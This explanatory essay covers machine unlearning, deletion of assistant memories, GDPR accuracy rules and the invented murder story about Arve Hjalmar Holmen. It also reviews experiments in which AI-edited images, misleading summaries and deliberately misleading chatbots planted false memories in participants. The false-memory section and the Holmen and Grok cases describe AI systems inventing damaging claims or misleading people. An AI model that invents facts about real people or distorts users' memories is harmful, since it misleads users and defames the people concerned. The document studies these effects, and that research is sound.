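A perfectly unlearned model would behave like one trained from the start without the forget set. Retraining a large model for every request would cost far too much, so researchers use this comparison mainly in small tests. TOFU uses fictitious authors who appear in no model's earlier training data, so researchers can train one model with the authors' details and another without them.

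That standard allows gap-filling. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) accepts that a retrained model may give plausible but wrong answers, because it lacks the evidence that was in the forget set. The paper defines unlearning as removing the influence of particular data, and treats getting the model to abstain as a separate goal.

The distinction is sound, but it makes a high score on an unlearning test easy to misread. If the retrained model invents a birthday for the forgotten author, an unlearned model can pass by inventing one just as readily. Kalai and Vempala's theorem also suggests that such inventions are likely, since unlearning turns a fact the model had seen into one it hasn't.

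Some researchers now try both to remove knowledge and to stop the model from inventing answers. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) separates forgetting from learning to refuse, in models that handle images as well as text. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) aims for unlearning without invented answers. Training a model only to refuse is easier, but may leave the knowledge in place.

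*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model that no longer states a fact can often still infer it from related facts it has kept. The paper proposes removing some of those supporting facts too, which makes it harder to decide what the forget set should include. A family who wanted a model to forget the diarist's illness might also have to remove mentions of her doctor, her absences from work and her sister's visits.

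### Deleting an assistant's memories

Many AI assistants keep notes about their users, for example that somebody has a daughter called Anna. The software stores these notes in an ordinary database and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. Deleting a note is much simpler than unlearning because it changes no parameters, and the next conversation can start without the note.

The same fact may survive elsewhere, though, such as in an old conversation that the assistant can still search, a summary of several conversations or another note. If a user deletes a note about her pregnancy but the assistant keeps one about her search for a cot, the model can easily infer what she deleted. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) covers unlearning in both models and agents, which can hold information in their stored records as well as in their parameters.

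If a company has also trained a model on the conversation, deleting the note does not remove the fact from that model. Keeping private material out of training avoids the problem. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that several technology companies had planned to train models on data from users' private messages. They have now promised not to. The promise also protects people who wrote to those users and never agreed to any use of an agent.

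Deleting information also creates a gap that a model may fill. If a user has an assistant delete her daughter's name and later asks for it, the assistant should say it has no record of the name. Replying "Emma" would respect the deletion, but the name would be made up.

### The false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organization to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when an organization no longer needs it. Both rules suit a database, where somebody can find an entry and correct or delete it.

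Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but the story correctly gave the number of his sons and his home town, Trondheim. The privacy organization noyb (2025) complained to Norway's regulator on his behalf in March 2025. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model to give accurate results about him. It also suggested a fine.

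Erasing data might not have helped. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen and Meyerdierks, 2026) points out that such inventions do not reproduce errors in the training data. There may have been no false document to put in a forget set, and removing the true facts about Holmen would have left the model with even less information about him. He needed the model to withhold an answer and reply that it had no reliable information about him.

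According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped producing the false story when it began to search the web for information about people. In a reply reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also stressed that the complaint concerned a version without web search. Search gives the model a source, but a private person may have almost no presence online, so the model still has to handle an empty result correctly.

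OpenAI had described another remedy in response to an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the company said it could not correct the data but could block it on certain prompts. Such a filter can stop a harmful answer quickly. But a filter on a name also affects everyone who shares that name, and it can miss someone a user describes without naming.

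noyb objects that the false information remains inside the system, where the GDPR still applies to it. That argument is strongest for a wrong date that the model repeats whenever somebody asks. It is weaker for a story that the model may have put together only once, because it isn't clear that the parameters contained the story before the model produced it.

### Where regulators stand in late 2026

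noyb's case page listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, with Ireland's Data Protection Commission now in charge. Jansen and Meyerdierks ask whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all, which comes before the question of accuracy. Their answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen appeared factual because it included a date, a town and a prison sentence.

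No earlier penalty offers a firm precedent. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over several GDPR violations connected with ChatGPT, but a court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. PPC Land reports that the court ruled Italy had no authority to judge the company, so the ruling did not clear OpenAI of the violations.

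Guidance has concentrated on what goes into a model. In July, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, opened a consultation on its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft recommends that developers collect data from reliable sources, record the date and validate the data before training. These steps should reduce errors that a model copies, but a model trained entirely on true documents could still have invented Holmen's crimes. The Irish regulator's September report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has separate headings for transparency, legal basis and the right to object, but none for accuracy or erasure.

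### What a test of true omission would measure

Searching the output for a forbidden word is not enough, as the family's request about Wednesday shows. Suppose the summary contains one of these sentences:

| Sentence in the summary | Reveals the illness? | Makes an unsupported claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "On Wednesday she was ill." | Yes | No |
| "On Wednesday the doctor came twice." | Indirectly | No, if the diary mentions the visits |
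| "On Wednesday she went to work." | No | Yes |
| "There is no entry for Wednesday." | No | Yes, because there is one |
| "This summary leaves out part of Wednesday's entry." | No, but it shows that something is missing | No |

A test that looked only for the word "ill" would pass four of the five, including the two false ones.

To measure indirect disclosure, researchers could ask people to guess the omitted content with and without the model's output:

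leak = P(correct guess | permitted material and output) − P(correct guess | permitted material)

If 20% of readers guess "illness" from the permitted parts of the diary and 50% guess it after also reading the summary, the leak is 30 percentage points. For a redacted report, researchers could prepare copies that differ only in the redacted name. A model given only the visible text should produce any particular name as often for one copy as for another. For unlearning, the baseline would be a model that never saw the forget set.

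A second score should count specific content that the model invents to replace the omitted material. Unlike the usual comparison for unlearning, it should count these inventions as failures even when a model retrained without that material makes them too. Testers would also need to state in advance whether the model may reveal that something is missing. A historian would normally want to know, but revealing that a passage is missing from a sealed medical file could itself harm the patient.

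Finally, the test should measure how much the model omits or forgets beyond what was requested. A summary that drops all of Wednesday to hide one sentence withholds too much, and so does a model that has unlearned one person and can no longer discuss others with the same surname. Testers should repeat all these measurements later in a conversation and after any further training, because a model that omits something at first may include it later.

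## Do readers keep a marked reconstruction apart from the record?

Supporters of marked reconstruction expect readers of a family history to remember that "[went to work]" was a guess about Thursday. If readers forget that, a blank would have been better. People who share Hartman's reasons for leaving a gap open can object to the guess even if every reader remembers that it is one. For ordinary gaps, though, the two sides disagree mainly about whether readers will remember, which researchers can test.

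A mark can fail because readers forget it or because somebody copies the material without it. Experiments mostly concern forgetting, while cases from genealogy and the news illustrate copying.

### Edited photographs

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people in the United States spent two minutes looking through 24 photographs. They played Pac-Man for two minutes and then saw a second set of photographs or videos, which differed between four groups of 50. One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw a set in which the researchers had changed 12 of the 24 with Adobe Photoshop's AI tools, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The third group saw five-second AI videos made from the original set, and the fourth saw videos made from the edited set.

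Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs, such as whether a bride had been smiling. The table shows the answers for the 12 photographs that had edited versions.

| Second set | Wrong | Correct | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same photographs | 18.9% | 66.2% | 15.0% |
| Videos of the original photographs | 23.7% | 58.2% | 18.2% |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% | 14.7% |
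| Videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% | 17.5% |

Edited photographs raised the rate of false memories by two-thirds, and videos of them doubled it. The share of "unsure" answers hardly changed, so the edits mostly led people to wrong answers rather than doubt. People's confidence in their false memories also rose, by a factor of 1.10 after edited photographs and 1.19 after the videos, but the statistical evidence for this rise is much weaker than for the rise in false memories.

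Every group saw the label "AI-enhanced image", including the group whose photographs had not changed. The experiment shows that false memories can form despite a label, but not whether they would be more common without one. An article from the MIT Media Lab reports that memories shift even when people know they are looking at AI-generated material. That is true of this experiment, but it does not mean labels are useless. This label did not show which photographs had been edited or what had changed, whereas brackets around a sentence or hatching on a patch of a painting show exactly which part is reconstructed.

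The memory test came minutes after the pictures, so the results can't show what people would believe a month later. Press coverage has not added a second experiment. *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (Yildirim, 2026) relays an October interview with Pattie Maes, one of the researchers, about what appears to be the same study.

### Misleading questions and summaries

The same laboratory tested whether a chatbot could distort a witness's memory. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a crime. One group was not interviewed afterwards, and the others answered questions from a written survey, a scripted chatbot or one that ran on a language model. Five of the questions were misleading. For instance, "What colour was the getaway car?" would be misleading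 if the robbers had left on foot.

The language model misled people on 36.4% of their answers to these questions, about three times the rate of false memories in the group without an interview. A week later the number of false memories had not fallen, and people were still more confident in them than the comparison group was in its own false memories. The study shows that false details can last at least a week, a longer delay than most of these experiments use, but it compared kinds of interviewer and did not test labels.

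Talking with a misleading chatbot may create more false memories than reading misleading text. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Some stopped there, while others went on to read an honest or misleading summary, or to discuss the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. People who talked to the misleading chatbot were almost three times as likely to form false memories as people who read only the article. The chatbots in these two experiments misled people by design, so the results do not show how often an ordinary assistant would.

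Experiments in 2026 used summaries, which are closer to the diary example. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno first had ChatGPT and Gemini summarize animated videos of traffic accidents. The summaries left out about half of the central events, and 95% of them didn't mention that a car had hit a pedestrian, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

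The researchers then showed 331 people a video of such an accident. One to two days later, each person read an accurate or a misleading summary of it and took a memory test. Those who read an accurate summary remembered the key details correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read a misleading one. This 39-percentage-point gap is much larger than the effect of edited photographs. The longer delay may be one reason, since participants' memories had time to fade before they read the summary.

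The problem is not unique to AI. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* describes an earlier experiment in which nearly 440 people watched faked film clips and about half misremembered the films. TweakTown's *Scientists prove they can implant false memories into people with AI-generated deepfakes* quotes the experiment's author, Gillian Murphy, as finding no special threat beyond "existing forms of misinformation". A human editor's unmarked guess could presumably mislead readers too.

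### What labels change

Sim, Eiger and Kohno also told some readers that an AI model had written the summary and others that a person had. This made no difference to how often readers accepted false details, and neither did their trust in AI or familiarity with it. This is the most direct evidence against relying on a general label.

Labels had equally little effect when the text was accurate. *Generating the Past* (2025) reports two experiments in which people read historical summaries and then took a knowledge test. Those who read AI summaries scored higher than those who read experts' blog posts or Wikipedia articles, whether or not they knew that AI had written the summaries. People seem to learn from an AI summary much as they would from any other text, which is harmful when the summary invents a detail.

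However, the warning "AI wrote this" covers a whole document, most of which may be accurate, so a reader can't act on it without checking every sentence. A note such as "the source has no entry for this day" identifies the sentence to distrust. None of these experiments marked the invented detail itself or compared a flat statement with a hedged one, so they don't show whether a reader who sees "she probably went to work" will still remember the "probably" a month later.

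Unlike an eyewitness to the accident, a reader of a family history who was born long after the diarist died has no memory of that Thursday for a summary to distort. The reader only has to remember which sentences came from the diary and which from the editor. Psychologists call this *source memory*.

People have trouble remembering where material came from even when they helped produce it. In a preregistered experiment, 184 people produced ideas and wrote them up, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they were worse at identifying the source of material when they had used the chatbot. Accuracy fell most when the chatbot had supplied only the idea or only the text. A diary with one reconstructed day also mixes sources, so readers may forget which day was reconstructed even if brackets marked it, although reading a marked page is a different task from writing with a chatbot.

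Asking readers to do something appears to work better than informing them. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report, and some received a version with errors. The errors impaired memory of the incident and changed how people judged it, especially among those who identified strongly with the police.

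The researchers tested two safeguards: having people look for errors in the report and having them watch the body-camera footage. Their journal article calls these "largely effective", but their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial. Both safeguards depend on having something to check the report against, either a recent memory of an accurate account or the footage. A reader can also check a claim about Friday against the diary, but for Thursday can only confirm that the diary has no entry.

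The assistant's design may also matter. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, had people watch a short robbery video and write down what they remembered with help from GPT. When GPT followed a protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the robbery matched their actual recall better than with the default version. This suggests that software can help people judge which parts of their own account to trust, though the study didn't test marking.

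### Family photographs without their labels

Genealogists already face this problem outside the laboratory. On her podcast, the photograph specialist Maureen Taylor (2026), in *AI-Altered Family Photos*, interviewed Jen Schaefer, a genealogist who discovered that a stranger had used AI to dramatically alter photographs of her grandparents. The stranger then uploaded the results to Find a Grave, a website of burial records. Schaefer knew the family's photographs, but a distant cousin who finds that page may have no other picture of the couple, and no memory of them, to compare with the altered ones.

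An AI restoration can show a different person, even when it is meant only as a repair. The Santa Barbara County Genealogical Society's *AI Does Not “Restore” or “Repair” Photos* reprints a passage in which the genealogist Steve Little compares a photograph of his grandfather with an AI "restoration" and writes that "the man on the right is not" his grandfather. The society notes that the teeth differ and the eyes seem to have swapped places. Little could see the change because he had the original photograph and knew his grandfather.

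The Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy has responded with three rules, which The Quantum Record's *Genealogists Warn that AI Image Generators Threaten Historical Records* summarizes:

1. Label an altered image clearly and visibly.
2. Cite the original and describe the changes.
3. Use the altered image as an illustration, never as evidence of who somebody was or of when and where the picture was taken.

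These rules allow marked reconstruction, but they require a description of what changed, which is more than the label in the MIT experiment provided. According to guidance from the New Zealand Society of Genealogists, researchers should be able to see the changes at a glance and still find the original.

But the rules work only while the label stays with the picture. A caption stays behind when somebody downloads the image and adds it to another family tree. A mark inside the picture survives unless somebody crops it out. Schaefer's case shows that a stranger can put a reconstruction where a family's descendants will look for evidence. It doesn't show how often labels disappear, or whether the stranger ever added one.

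### A generated face and a wrong name

Grok invented a face for the masked ICE agent in Minneapolis, and within hours the image was being shared without its context. The users who requested it knew where it came from, but Lead Stories (2026) reproduces a post that presented one version as the agent's real face and didn't say that Grok had made it.

The image spread along with the name Steve Grove. According to NPR, people directed their anger at two men with that name, the owner of a gun shop in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Neither had any connection to the shooting, and news organizations later identified the agent as someone else. PolitiFact notes that the shop owner resembled the man in the generated images. The owner said he had never been to Minnesota.

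The resemblance probably made the false accusation more convincing, but NPR could not immediately establish where the name came from. Somebody may have matched the face in the picture to the shop owner, or the name may have come first. The publisher's case suggests that a name was enough to attract abuse.

People often call such pictures "enhanced" or "sharpened", which makes invented details sound like a clearer view. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement can produce a face that is clear but useless for identifying anyone. Enhancement can alter the evidence even when there is no mask to remove. Later that month, people shared an AI-enhanced still from a real video of ICE agents shooting Alex Pretti, also in Minneapolis. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that in the enhanced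 still, one agent's head was missing and a leg had blended into a gun on the ground.

Many people in the Grok case never saw a label, so it could fail without anyone forgetting it. Leaving the mask in place would have helped the two men, but better memory for labels would not have.

### Building a remembered street together

Supporters of reconstruction can reply that the critics compare it with perfect memory, which nobody has. Bartlett's readers changed their story with each retelling long before AI existed. In the MIT experiment, people who saw only the original photographs gave wrong answers 18.9% of the time. If people reconstruct the past whenever they recall it, it may be better to do so openly and with others than alone.

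Yang, Nah and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *From Remembering to Shaping*. They put nine pairs of people into a shared virtual-reality model of central Shanghai and asked each pair to build a street as they imagined it. All 18 participants had lived, worked or studied in the city for at least three of the previous ten years. Participants described objects aloud, a researcher typed the descriptions into an image generator, and a second model turned the pictures into three-dimensional objects that the pair could move around.

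A generated object sometimes prompted a memory. When one participant generated a plain breakfast shop, her partner recalled that the one he knew always had a big steamer at the entrance, and they added it. In another pair, one woman thought of Shanghai mainly as skyscrapers and couldn't picture the older "French Concession style" that her partner kept describing, so her partner generated a building in that style and walked her through it. Two people may not notice such differences in conversation, because they can use the same words for different streets, but a model they can both see makes the differences visible.

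The same sessions also show how quickly people can abandon a memory. One pair recreated a narrow street, which one participant found authentic but oppressive. His partner moved the buildings apart, and the first man asked whether they could "repair" the memory. They then planned a plaza. The partner later remarked that they had wanted a narrow street and now had an avenue.

When a pair asked for an office building, the generator also added shops, a small plaza and flower beds that nobody had requested. The pair thought the scene was very like the streets they remembered and expanded it. They may have remembered such a plaza, or they may have recognized a typical one. Yang and colleagues did not test the accuracy of anyone's recall, and since they had asked for an imagined street, invention was not a mistake. Their study does offer a way to separate what people remembered from what the generator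 added. The system logged each prompt with its time, and the researchers recorded the conversation, so somebody could later work out who remembered the steamer and that nobody had asked for the plaza.

A family could do something similar with the diary by keeping the pages, the relative's recollections and the model's suggestions in separate columns. Yang and colleagues' study can't tell us whether the family would still remember next year which column each detail came from.

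### A test after six weeks

The missing experiment would put the mark on the gap itself and wait. Each participant would read a short diary with one lost day, in one of four versions:

| Version | Text for Thursday |
|---|---|
| Unmarked | On Thursday she quarrelled with her sister. |
| Marked | [On Thursday she quarrelled with her sister.] |
| Hedged | On Thursday she may have quarrelled with her sister. |
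| Empty | There is no entry for Thursday. |

The marked version would open with a note explaining that brackets enclose an editor's guess. The guess should be something readers would not come up with on their own. If it were "she went to work", many readers of the empty version would later give the same answer, because most people work on Thursdays.

Half the participants would take a test the same day and the other half six weeks later. They need to be different people, because an early test would remind participants of the brackets. The main question would be what the diary records for Thursday, with "no entry" and "I don't remember" among the answers. For each version, researchers would calculate

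false attribution = P(answers "a quarrel" | this version) − P(answers "a quarrel" | empty version)

Suppose, using invented figures, that after six weeks 45% of readers of the unmarked version answer "a quarrel", compared with 25% of readers of the marked version and 5% of readers of the empty one. Subtracting the 5% baseline leaves false attribution of 40 percentage points without brackets and 20 with them. The brackets would have prevented half of the errors, but a marked guess would still cause 20 percentage points more false attribution than leaving the gap open.

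A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate of the answer and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a rate of 25% and a difference of 10 points, n = 16 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.01 = 300. Four versions and two delays would therefore take 2,400 people, far more than any of the experiments on false memory described above.

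The researchers should also ask some participants to summarize the diary for a friend, and count how many summaries keep the brackets or the "may have". That would measure how often the marking is lost in copying, which caused the harm in Minneapolis. Finally, they should test whether a marked guess is useful, for example by asking readers what other records they would look for. Readers might think of the sister's letters if they see a guess about a quarrel, but look no further if they see "no entry". If the guess brings no such benefit, even a small rate of false attribution would be reason enough to leave the gap blank.
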